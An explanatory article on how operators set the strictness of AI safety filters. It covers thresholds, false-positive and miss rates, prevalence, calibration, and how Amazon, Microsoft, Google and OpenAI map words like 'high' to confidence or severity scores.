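# How operators can state their risk tolerance to an AI safety filter

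## What does an operator choose when it sets a filter's strength?

A safety filter is software that sits between an AI model and the people who use it. It checks the text going into the model (prompts) and coming out (responses), and blocks or flags whatever looks harmful. Most companies that offer an AI product to the public did not build the model themselves. A bank might rent one for its help desk, or a games studio might rent one to write dialogue, and each has to decide how strict its filter should be. A company or individual developer in this position is an operator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same term for those who develop products on its platform, and calls the people who interact with those products users.

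Vendors usually let the operator adjust the filter through a strength setting, such as low, medium or high. A stricter setting blocks more, but the operator can't easily tell from the label how much more, or how much of the additional blocked content is harmless. Those amounts determine whether the bank's customers can ask about fraud without being refused.

AWS's manual page *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the filter checks the prompt first. If the prompt fails, the system sends the user a message the operator prepared in advance and discards anything the model produced. If the prompt passes, the filter then checks the model's response. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes much the same process, in which a set of classification models checks both the prompt and the response.

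### From a score to a decision

A filter uses a classifier, a program that gives each item a numerical score. A higher score means that the item is more likely to be harmful, or that the harm is more severe. Some classifiers are small networks that do nothing else. Others are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify items.

A score doesn't block anything by itself, as AWS's *Score definitions* points out. The filter also needs a threshold, the score or level at or above which it acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains the idea with spam. If a model gives an email a score of 0.75, the email goes to the spam folder when the threshold is 0.7 and to the inbox when the threshold is 0.8. An operator that picks a strength setting is in effect picking a threshold, usually without seeing the number.

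Each message is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either blocks it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The filter is correct when it blocks a harmful message or lets a harmless one through. It makes an error when it lets a harmful message through (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false positive).

Four rates describe how often these things happen, and it pays to watch what each one is a share *of*:

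- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks.
- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that are in fact harmful.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

A threshold's operating point is the false positive rate and miss rate it produces on given traffic. The false positive rate differs from precision, though people often confuse the two because both seem to measure how often the filter blocks the wrong thing. For example, a filter can block only 1% of harmless messages and still be wrong more than half the time it blocks something.

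A hypothetical operator handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. Its filter has three settings. The lenient one catches 60% of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the middle one catches 80% with a rate of 1%, and the strict one catches 95% with a rate of 5%.

| Setting | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
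|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 400 | 99 | about 86% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 990 | about 45% |
| Strict | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | about 16% |

On the strict setting, roughly five out of six blocked messages are innocent. An operator might reasonably accept that rate, though a crisis line for teenagers and a recipe site would probably judge it differently. But the rate is important, and an operator who chose "strict" could not have learned it from the label.

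### The list of operating points

The three settings are three of many possible thresholds. The classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the two error rates for every threshold, measured on the same traffic. It is usually drawn with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harm caught, which is one minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis. At one end of the curve, the threshold is above every score, so the filter blocks nothing and misses all the harm. At the other end, the threshold is so low that the filter blocks everything, including harmless traffic. An operator who changes only the threshold can reach only the results on this curve.

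According to a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, lowering the threshold moves a filter along the curve, raising both the share of harm caught and the false positive rate. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a better classifier, one whose scores separate harmful from harmless items more cleanly, which shifts the whole curve. A common measure of the curve's overall quality is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. A coin flip has an area of 0.5 and a perfect classifier has an area of 1.

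Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, a report on a family of small Polish-language classifiers, compare a larger and a smaller model on a test set of 4,590 texts. With five categories of harm pooled, both models had a false positive rate of 3.2%, but the larger model caught 83.5% of the harm and the smaller one 80.8%. The larger model therefore has a slightly better trade-off curve.

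In the other case, the developers changed a setting. Version 1.0 of the smaller model overreacted to anything about crime, so they corrected the threshold for that category in version 1.1. The reported percentages imply that, of 3,000 ordinary user prompts, version 1.0 flagged 110, 36 of them wrongly, and version 1.1 flagged 85, 19 of them wrongly. Precision rose from 67% to 78%, but on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share caught fell from 70% to 56%. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the threshold. That can't be quite right, because the area under the curve on the toxic set also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959. This measure covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold alone can't alter it, and the scores themselves must have shifted somewhat too. Still, most of the change looks like a trade of fewer false alarms for more missed toxic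 prompts, so a user who took "improved" to mean that version 1.1 catches more would have been mistaken.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't show where on the curve a filter sits. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a group of language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% accuracy and OLMo-2-7B scored 68%, but the two fail in opposite directions. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% and missed 54%.

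Precision alone is just as misleading, because a filter that rarely acts can easily be right when it does. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) includes a model, Laya, that reached 72.3% precision on a collection of hate speech but caught only 6.1% of the hateful items.

### Why traffic changes the result

Now suppose only 0.1% of the 100,000 messages are harmful. The filter's thresholds and two error rates stay the same.

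| Setting | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 40 | about 100 | about 38% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 999 | about 7% |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | about 2% |

The filter now catches a tenth as many harmful messages, but it blocks about as many harmless ones as before, because nearly all the traffic was already harmless. Precision therefore falls sharply, and on the strict setting 49 of every 50 blocked messages are harmless.

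There is a tidy way to see why. Write π for prevalence, *c* for the share of harm caught and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*).

A block multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by *c*/*f*. The multiplier is 600 for the lenient setting (60% divided by 0.1%), 80 for the middle one, and 19 for the strict one. When 1% of traffic is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and a multiplier of 19 raises them to only 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. When 0.1% is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same multiplier raises them to only 19 to 999. The setting determines the multiplier, but no vendor can know the starting odds in advance because they depend on the operator's users.

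For the same reason, filters look better in tests than in use, since test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful text than real traffic does. On a set that is half harmful, as Hu's is, the strict setting would show a precision of 95% instead of 16%. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe an extreme case, using another Polish classifier and the same 520 toxic prompts, 97% of which concern crime. A dummy program that answers "crime" to everything has an F1 score of 0.910 on part of that set. F1 combines precision with the share of harm caught, and a perfect score is 1. When Górski and colleagues chose thresholds using the set, the resulting filter flagged every safe text as crime. Adding safe text to the data used to choose the thresholds gave them a filter they could deploy, but it caught less of the adversarial material.

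The figures are worse for ordinary traffic. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven models at their default thresholds on the 3,000 everyday prompts, and precision ranged from 78% down to 8%. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta, had the lowest precision. It flagged 537 prompts, and human annotators found 42 of them harmful by the model's own definitions. The invented table is therefore plausible. The annotators looked only at prompts that at least one model had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts all seven missed.

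The false positive rate can also change with the traffic, because some harmless messages, such as questions about the history of poison gas, are harder to pass than others, such as homework questions. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one large collection of real chatbot conversations. On harmless prompts from a second collection, cleaned the same way, those thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. At those rates, an operator who expected 990 wrongful blocks a day in the example with 99,000 harmless messages would get between 1,980 and 3,564. An operating point depends on both the threshold and the traffic, so a quoted operating point is incomplete unless it names the traffic.

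An operator can't learn any of these numbers from the labels "lenient", "middle" and "strict". Another vendor could correctly use the same three labels for settings that catch 30%, 50% and 70% of the harm, because the labels only indicate an order. A vendor can't put precision on a label, because it depends on the operator's own prevalence. It could include the two error rates if it also named the reference set, which is the fixed, labelled collection of items on which it measured the errors and set the threshold. The operator would then have to judge how closely that collection resembles its own users.

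### What the score measures

A score of 0.8 means "80% likely to be harmful" only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of all the items that score 0.8 really are harmful. Many scores aren't calibrated. Hu found every general-purpose model in the test overconfident, some of them extremely so, and then applied a standard correction called temperature scaling. It divides the log of the odds that a score implies by one fixed number per model, the temperature. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 2.7 lowers a raw score of 0.99 to about 0.85, and a temperature of 9.0 lowers it to about 0.62.

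The repair cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions, because dividing by a constant keeps the items in the same order and each one on the same side of the halfway mark. Good calibration therefore doesn't determine how strict a filter is or how well it works. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harm.

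Calibration also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, so 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. If only 1% of messages in real traffic are harmful, and the harmful and harmless messages look the same as those in the test set, about 4% of the messages scored at 0.8 will be harmful.

A filter's score can measure severity rather than confidence. Confidence is how sure the classifier is that an item belongs to a harm category, and severity is how bad the item would be if it does. Items often score high on one and low on the other. A message calling another player an idiot is almost certainly an insult, but almost certainly a trivial one. A question about how many painkillers make a fatal dose mostly comes from worried parents and crime novelists, but sometimes it comes from someone planning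 suicide, so the classifier's confidence may be low even though the possible harm is death. A filter that acts on confidence alone stops the insult and lets the question through, when most operators would want the opposite.

Google's *Safety settings* gives a milder example, in which "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may well find the second sentence more severe. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the company's cloud service, gives probability and severity separately. Its sample output for one blocked response shows a 0.95 probability that the text is dangerous content and a severity of 0.43. AWS tells operators that the severity score in its content filters describes the content, not the model's certainty.

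Any score that ranks items yields an ROC curve, so everything above about thresholds and errors applies to both probability and severity scores. But the meaning of "block at medium and above" depends on whether "medium" means "fairly likely to be an insult" or "a fairly bad insult", and products differ on which they use.

### What an operator might want to state

Behind the choice of a word there are really three separate matters, and an operator could have a firm view on any of them.

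One choice is what counts as harmful. A publisher of horror fiction and a maths tutor for ten-year-olds disagree about whether a stabbing scene is harmful. A threshold is a poor way to settle this, because if the publisher lowers its filter's strength until stabbing scenes get through, real threats with similar scores get through too. Filters have built-in definitions of harm, and these vary. The models that Wróbel and colleagues compared use between five and fourteen categories of harm, and the annotators had to judge flagged texts separately under each model's rules.

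An operator could also state how many errors of each kind it will tolerate by setting a target error rate, which is a limit on the false positive rate or the miss rate that the system must meet. In the example, "Block no more than 1% of harmless messages" selects the middle setting, which misses 200 messages a day. If the operator also requires a miss rate of 5% or less, none of the three settings meets both limits. Stating the limits lets the operator discover this before launch, which choosing from a menu of three words would not.

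The last is how the errors trade off against each other. In the first table, moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 150 more harmful messages a day but blocks 3,960 more harmless ones, or about 26 for each additional harmful message stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the operator's cost ratio, which is how many times worse it considers a miss than a false positive. The strict setting is worthwhile at a ratio of 50 but not at 5.

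## How do today's filters turn a word into a decision?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offer safety filters, but none asks the operator for a cost ratio or a target error rate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let the operator choose from a short menu of words. OpenAI provides its classifier's scores instead.

When a filter offers a menu of words, the vendor chooses the cutoffs that divide the classifier's scores into levels, usually four, and so decides which messages fall in each level. The operator then picks the lowest level that the filter should block.

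### Confidence at Amazon, severity at Microsoft

Amazon Bedrock is a service for renting AI models, and Guardrails is its filter. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that checks each prompt and response against six categories of harm and rates its confidence in each category as none, low, medium or high. A single statement might count as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and an insult with low confidence.

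The operator then chooses a strength for each category. A stronger filter needs less confidence to block text. Low strength blocks only text that the classifier put in the category with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks text classified with medium confidence. High strength, which AWS calls the strictest configuration, also blocks text classified with low confidence, so only text at the "none" level gets through.

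AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a reference page for programmers, lists separate filter strengths for prompts and responses. It also lists an option to report harmful content without blocking it, so an operator can count what a setting would block before turning it on.

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models, instead ranks text by severity as safe, low, medium or high. The operator's threshold is the lowest severity that the filter flags. At "low", the filter flags everything of low severity or above, while at "high" it flags only the most severe content. "High" is therefore the strictest setting on Bedrock but the most lenient on Foundry, short of turning the filter off.

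An operator that runs one product on both services and writes "high" in both configuration files gets two very different filters. Reversing one of the scales isn't enough to fix this, because Foundry ranks content by severity and Bedrock ranks it by the classifier's confidence. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Foundry should block that only at its strictest threshold. A classifier would probably be very confident that the same sentence is an insult, and in that case Bedrock's insult filter blocks it at every strength, including the most lenient.

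The question about a fatal dose of painkillers could produce the opposite results. If Bedrock's classifier had low confidence that the question was harmful, only the high strength setting would block it. If Foundry's classifier rated the question as high severity, every threshold would block it.

### Microsoft's reversed labels

In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation contradicted itself about which filter threshold was stricter. It described the low threshold as flagging content at low severity and higher, but labeled it the "Least restrictive setting". It described the high threshold as flagging only the most severe content, but labeled it the "Most restrictive setting". Microsoft's overview of Foundry's guardrails used the same labels. If the descriptions are right, the labels are backwards, because a filter that flags more content restricts users more.

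The overview's troubleshooting list includes a severity level "set too restrictively (High blocking)" among the reasons Foundry might block legitimate content. This rules out the charitable reading, in which "restrictive" refers to how narrow the flagged set is.

The same month, Microsoft followed the labels in its setup guide, which advised operators to "Start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher severity thresholds and adjusting downward. An operator who did this would launch with the most lenient setting, and each change meant to relax the filter would make it stricter.

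Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, an earlier page for the previous version of the Foundry portal, describes the direction correctly. On that page, the strictest configuration filters content at low, medium and high severity, and the default threshold is medium. Microsoft may have since corrected the June pages.

The mix-up may have started in the portal, the website where operators change these settings, because its labels describe the amount of blocking. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a customer's post on Microsoft's support forum, gives "Lowest blocking" as the label for stopping only high-severity content. An unofficial guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, gives "High blocking" as the label for stopping everything from low severity up. So "high" means strict in the portal but lenient in the list of thresholds.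 Using the portal's meaning in that list would have produced this contradiction, though it is a guess that this happened.

At least one customer has already lost time to this confusion. In *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, Kumar (2025) described spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended "high" to let more severe content through. Kumar tried it, found that the filter blocked more, and went back to "low". This is one user's account, but it is consistent with the portal's labels.

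An operator can find out with one test whether "high" means strict, by setting the filter to "high" and sending a mild insult of the kind Microsoft rates as low severity. If the filter blocks the insult, "high" means strict.

### The highest severity allowed

Windows AI, Microsoft's interface for apps that use models on a Windows PC, uses the same words in a third way. The programmer sets a property called `PromptMaxAllowedSeverityLevel` to the highest severity that the filter lets through.

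The classifier underneath Foundry uses a finer scale than Foundry itself. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, it grades text from 0 to 7 and can merge neighbouring grades in pairs. Going by Microsoft's example sentences for both scales, "safe" covers grades 0 and 1, "low" covers 2 and 3, "medium" covers 4 and 5, and "high" covers 6 and 7.

Microsoft says that on Windows, "low" lets through grades 0 and 1, and "medium", the default, lets through grades 0 to 3. Foundry's low and medium thresholds let through the same numbers, so the two products behave alike at both settings if they use the same grades. But a programmer who read the Windows property name literally and set the maximum allowed severity to "low" would expect low-severity content to pass. By Foundry's definitions, only "safe" content would.

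Microsoft's description of the "high" setting on Windows is inconsistent. Microsoft lists the setting as unavailable because the filter currently blocks content at "severity level 3+", but the medium setting is supposed to let grade 3 through. Its sample code also sets one category to "high". Microsoft's example of grade 3 in the self-harm category is a person asking for advice about thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, and it's unclear whether the default setting would let that message through.

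### Two scores at Google

Google's filters for its Gemini models use both kinds of ranking. On Google's cloud platform, the adjustable filters check a model's responses for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They give each response a probability score and a severity score in each category, both between 0 and 1. Google sorts each score into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high.

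An operator who configures the filter in code chooses a threshold such as "block low and above" or "block only high". By default, the filter blocks a response when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level. Google calls this method SEVERITY, even though it uses both scores. The alternative, PROBABILITY, ignores severity. Google's web console offers no choice of method, because its settings ("Block few", "Block some" and "Block most") use probability alone.

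So two operators can pick the same blocking level and get different filters. Each score has four levels, which makes 16 combinations. Blocking at medium and above stops 12 of them under the default method in code, but only 8 in the console. These aren't block rates, because some combinations are more common than others, but the default method never blocks less than the console does at the same level. In one of Google's sample outputs, a response has a hate speech probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a hate speech severity of 0.28 (low). "Block low and above" in code stops this response, while "Block most" in the console lets it through.

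Neither method uses severity alone, so an operator can't set the filter to block severe content and ignore trivial content. A response that is almost certainly a trivial insult has a high probability score, and both methods block it at any threshold. The operator also can't require a response to reach the threshold on both scores.

Google's threshold names make clear which settings are stricter, since nobody is likely to mistake "block only high" for the strictest. How much each setting blocks is less clear. Google notes that "block only high", the name used in code, will block most of the content classified as dangerous, but the console calls blocking only high-probability content "Block few". Both descriptions can be true if "most" refers to a share of the dangerous content and "few" to a share of all responses.

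Google doesn't publish the cutoffs between its levels, but its sample outputs give some idea of where they lie.

| Type of score | Number in the sample | Level in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.19 | Negligible |
| Probability | 0.23 | Negligible |
| Severity | 0.28 | Low |
| Severity | 0.31 | Medium |
| Severity | 0.43 | Medium |
| Probability | 0.72 | Medium |
| Probability | 0.95 | High |

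Scores that are close together can get different words. Three scores between 0.23 and 0.31 are labeled negligible, low and medium, while 0.31 and 0.72 are both medium. If the samples reflect the real cutoffs, the "low" band for severity lies between 0.19 and 0.31, so it is at most 0.12 wide. Google describes its scores as rounded to one decimal place, although the samples show many more. After rounding, 0.28 and 0.31 would both be 0.3, so an operator couldn't tell from the number which was low and which was medium.

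These illustrations come from two examples in a manual and cover several categories of harm, so they are weak evidence about the live system. They also don't show whether probability and severity have the same cutoffs. A single set at 0.25, 0.3 and 0.8 would fit every row in the table, and so would many others.

### Scores without a strength setting

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free web service that checks text or images sent by an operator's software. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories. For each one, the service returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence. It also returns one overall flag. The service doesn't block anything itself, and OpenAI advises operators to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

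An operator can follow the flags, which rely on cutoffs that OpenAI doesn't publish, or set its own thresholds on the scores. In OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. These results are consistent with a cutoff of 0.5 but don't confirm it.

OpenAI's moderation service probably uses different cutoffs for violence and graphic violence. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. OpenAI's own sample includes a higher score for graphic violence that was not flagged.

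Under the same assumption, an older OpenAI model erred in the other direction. In *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, the model didn't flag a request for a plan to hurt someone, which it scored 0.926 for violence, but did flag a similar request that named a group of people, which it scored 0.960. If the violence flag depended only on the violence score, the cutoff was between those two scores. One participant suspected that scores in other categories also mattered.

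The user with the flagged image also asked whether a sexual score above 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The score doesn't show which, because it measures confidence, not severity.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of harm caught at every possible threshold. The areas range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Like the area under the ROC curve, this figure summarises all the thresholds. An operator who relies on the flags needs the error rates at one threshold, which OpenAI does not give.

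Amazon now offers something similar for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that returns numeric scores so that operators can set their own thresholds at each step. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* calls the interface "detect-only", so the operator's own software must decide whether to block, retry or do something else.

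An operator who moves from Amazon's worded filter to this interface has to reverse the direction of the setting, because a higher strength is stricter but a higher numeric threshold is more lenient. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* recommends the lower end of the range for a highly restricted experience.

The ranking also changes from confidence to severity. AWS defines severity here as how strongly the content matches the harm category, while Microsoft defines it as how bad the consequences of showing the content would be. An obvious but trivial insult would probably score high under AWS's definition and low under Microsoft's.

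### The mappings side by side

| Service | What it ranks | What "high" blocks | Published numeric cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, worded filter | Confidence | Low, medium and high confidence (strictest) | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity | High severity only (most lenient) | Partial: eight grades merge into four levels |
| Google Gemini, default method in code | Probability and severity | Anything high on either score (most lenient) | None |
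| Google Gemini, web console | Probability | High probability only, under the name "Block few" (most lenient) | None |
| Windows AI | Severity | Unclear: Microsoft lists "high" as unavailable | Partial: the grades that "low" and "medium" let through |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Confidence | Nothing: it has no strength setting | None |

From Microsoft's partial cutoffs, an operator can learn that "medium" begins at grade 4, but grade 4 is itself a verbal description of a kind of content. The operator can't tell from the number how often the classifier gives that grade to harmless messages.

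### What four levels leave out

Four levels have only three boundaries between them, so an operator can reach only three points on the filter's ROC curve, apart from turning the filter off. With the hypothetical three-setting filter, an operator willing to accept a false positive rate of 2% would have to use the middle setting, which has a rate of 1%. The classifier could support a threshold between the middle and strict settings that raised the rate to 2% and would probably catch more, but the menu doesn't include one.

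A single level can also cover different kinds of messages. In Microsoft's self-harm category, the example for grade 2 is "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair," and the example for grade 3 is the bereaved person asking for help. Both grades are "low" on Foundry, so every threshold treats the two messages alike. A literature course and a bereavement forum would each have reason to handle them differently.

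A finer scale wouldn't necessarily help the forum. A threshold at grade 3 would block the plea for help and let Oedipus through, which is the opposite of what a forum for bereaved people needs. More levels help only operators who agree with how the classifier ranks content.

It's also harder to see which decisions were close. In Google's samples, severity scores of 0.28 and 0.31 get different words, while 0.31 and 0.43 get the same one. An operator that wants a person to review borderline cases needs to know which ones they are. Google returns the numbers along with the words. According to Microsoft, Foundry's reports on individual messages give only the words, and so does Amazon's worded filter, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*.

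An operator whose filter returns only words can still estimate what share of each level is harmful by having people label a few hundred of its own messages from that level. If 30% of the messages at "medium" turn out to be harmful, the operator can expect about 70% of the messages it blocks at that level to be harmless. But it can't block only the worse half of the level.

Replacing words with numbers doesn't guarantee a finer scale either. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), a copy of an Amazon blog post, explains that the new interface's confidence score for personal data takes only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An operator who raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 would change nothing, because the filter would still act only on scores of 0.8 and 1.

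### The case for words

Words are simpler to use than numbers. A developer adding a filter to a recipe app can choose "medium" without ever having heard of a false positive rate. Words are also hard to mistake for probabilities, while uncalibrated scores can mislead even people who know some statistics.

Words also let a vendor improve its classifier without breaking its customers' software. Suppose a vendor releases a new model that ranks messages just as well as the old one but scores each one 0.1 lower. An operator whose code blocks everything at 0.7 and above will start to miss messages it used to catch. If the code blocks at "medium" instead, the vendor can move that level's cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6, and the operator will notice no difference.

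Google Cloud says the likelihood levels in its image-analysis service, a separate product from Gemini, are "intended to give clients highly stable results across model upgrades". OpenAI supplies numerical scores instead, and warns that operators who rely on them may need to recalibrate their policies over time because the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint.

The argument from stability is good, but it depends on the vendor resetting the cutoffs so that each word keeps its meaning. An operator who sees only words can't easily check whether the vendor has done this. "Medium" can stay in the configuration file for years while the share of harmless messages it blocks goes up or down.

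The argument from simplicity is weaker, because a vendor can explain a number in a few sentences. IBM lets operators set a threshold anywhere from 0 to 1. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains that a value such as 0.1 or 0.2 makes the filter more likely to identify harmful content but also more likely to react to safe content, and that a value such as 0.8 or 0.9 risks missing harm. Operators can learn from this that a lower threshold is stricter and reacts to more safe content, but without error rates they can't tell how much more.

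Vendors can also offer both levels and scores. Google's filter acts on levels but returns the scores behind them, so an operator can leave "medium" in its code and use the scores to study what the filter does. This only works with the filter on, because Google returns no scores when the setting is "off".

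## Does "high" mean the same thing for every kind of harm?

Amazon and Microsoft let the operator set a separate strength for each kind of harm. An operator in a hurry will probably pick "medium" for all of them. Whether that policy is as even-handed as it looks depends first on how the vendor defines "medium" in each category.

### The same word in four categories

Microsoft grades text on Foundry for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and publishes a definition and an example for each severity level. It rates instructions for suicide as high-severity self-harm, but instructions for a violent act against someone else as only medium-severity violence. Its example of the latter is advice to travel to another city and shoot a stranger. An operator who blocks only high-severity content in both categories will block the suicide instructions but allow the advice to shoot a stranger.

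| Content | Category | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help with thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm | Low |
| Instructions for drastic, unhealthy weight loss | Self-harm | Low |
| A wish to die by suicide | Self-harm | Medium |
| Instructions for suicide | Self-harm | High |
| A historical reference to the Holocaust, without endorsement | Violence | Medium |
| Instructions for attacking a person | Violence | Medium |
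| Denial of the Holocaust | Hate | Medium |
| An advertisement for sex toys | Sexual | Medium |
| A detailed description of sexual activity | Sexual | High |
| Child sexual abuse material | Sexual | High |

Some levels cover very different content even within one category. A publisher of erotic novels can't use this setting to allow detailed sex scenes without also allowing child abuse material, because both are rated "high" and the only way to allow "high" content is to turn the filter off.

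The Holocaust reference is an odd fit for "medium". Microsoft summarises that level as graphic depictions, bullying, or content that promotes harmful acts, and a sentence in a history textbook may be none of these. Microsoft also lists history and education among the contexts in which violent terms are "safe". The sentence could therefore be "safe" or "medium", and the operator has to test which level the classifier assigns.

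*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's earlier moderation model. Its rules didn't count neutral depictions of violence in context, or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, as undesired. Microsoft, by contrast, grades a slur quoted directly in a research paper as low-severity hate. Fiction remained a problem at OpenAI too. Markov and colleagues would label "I will kill you" as violence, but they note that it may be acceptable in a story.

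The same category name can also cover different harms at different vendors. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual moderation classifier, matches several vendors' categories to its own. Microsoft's "hate" corresponds to both hate and insults, Amazon's "hate" to hate alone, and OpenAI's "harassment" to insults. An operator who copies its "hate" setting from Microsoft to Amazon may stop filtering insults without noticing.

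### What three operators would get from "medium"

A Holocaust museum, a crisis line and a game studio could each set all four of Foundry's filters to "medium", which blocks content of medium severity and above. Under Microsoft's written definitions, they would get very different results, though the classifier's ratings may not always match those definitions.

The museum's filter would block Holocaust denial, as the museum presumably wants, but it might also block visitors' questions about the Holocaust, which the museum's chatbot should answer. The museum could let the questions through by blocking only high-severity violence, but then instructions for attacking someone would pass too. Images raise the same problem. Microsoft grades images of enslavement as medium-severity violence, but gives historical photos of emancipation as an example of safe content in the hate category. In an exhibition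 on American slavery, the filter might therefore block images of enslavement and allow only those of emancipation.

The crisis line's filter would let through a person who asks for help with thoughts of self-harm, but it might block one who expresses a wish to die, because Microsoft grades desires and personal experiences concerning suicide as medium severity. Blocking only high-severity content would let that person through, along with anyone who writes "Go kill yourself, you are worthless", which is also medium. Every threshold would block a caller who asks about methods, though a crisis line would probably rather pass that caller to a human than send a prepared refusal.

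The filter works best for the game studio. It would allow most of the script, because violent scenes in fiction are low severity if they don't glorify violence, and so is limited hate speech between fictional characters. It would block bullying in the players' chat, which is medium severity. But threats are also medium, so it would block villains' threats in the script too.

Microsoft advises operators with educational, medical or creative content to consider whether they need a custom content policy, and all three of these operators probably do.

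### How well a classifier recognises each harm

Even if every vendor wrote perfectly matched definitions, classifiers would still recognise some harms better than others. The areas under the precision-recall curve that OpenAI publishes for its 13 categories differ widely.

| Broad category | Area | Narrower category | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
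| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Each area is the classifier's average precision as the threshold falls and the classifier goes from catching almost none of the harm to catching all of it. A classifier that scores items at random has an area roughly equal to the prevalence of harm in the test set: 0.5 if half the items are harmful, and 0.01 if 1% are. A real classifier's area depends on prevalence too. The middle setting in the earlier example catches 80% of harm with a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision is about 99% on a test set that is half harmful and 45% on one that is 1% harmful, so that point on the curve is lower on the second test set even though the classifier is the same.

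An area of 0.637 for threatening harassment might therefore be good if the test set contains few such threats, but poor if it contains many. All seven narrower categories in the table have smaller areas than the broad categories they belong to. Rarity could explain some of this, because a test set usually contains fewer threats than insults. But it may also be harder to tell a threat from an insult than to notice that someone is being unpleasant, and we can't tell from the areas alone how much each factor contributes.

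The order of the categories can also change with the data. In the tests by Markov and colleagues, the area for self-harm was 0.807 on public data and 0.621 on traffic from OpenAI's own customers. For hateful threats it was 0.727 on public data and 0.851 on customer traffic, so the order reversed. The models in the two tests had different training, which may account for part of the reversal. *LionGuard 2* shows a larger change for one OpenAI category, violence, which had an F1 score of 39.1% on one public test set and 87.8% on another.

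Outsiders have had trouble making the same comparison for other vendors. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of filters but did not use the area under the precision-recall curve, because Microsoft's and Amazon's filters didn't return the scores needed to compute it.

### From the area to the errors

Two classifiers with the same area under the precision-recall curve can make very different errors at a given setting. Suppose one classifier has a precision of 100% until it has caught half the harm, and 50% from then on. Another has a precision of 75% throughout. Both have an area of 0.75. If an operator only needs to catch 40% of the harm, the first classifier is better, because none of its blocks would be wrong, compared with a quarter of the second's. If the operator needs to catch 90%, the second is better, because half of the first classifier's blocks could be wrong at that setting, compared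 with a quarter of the second's.

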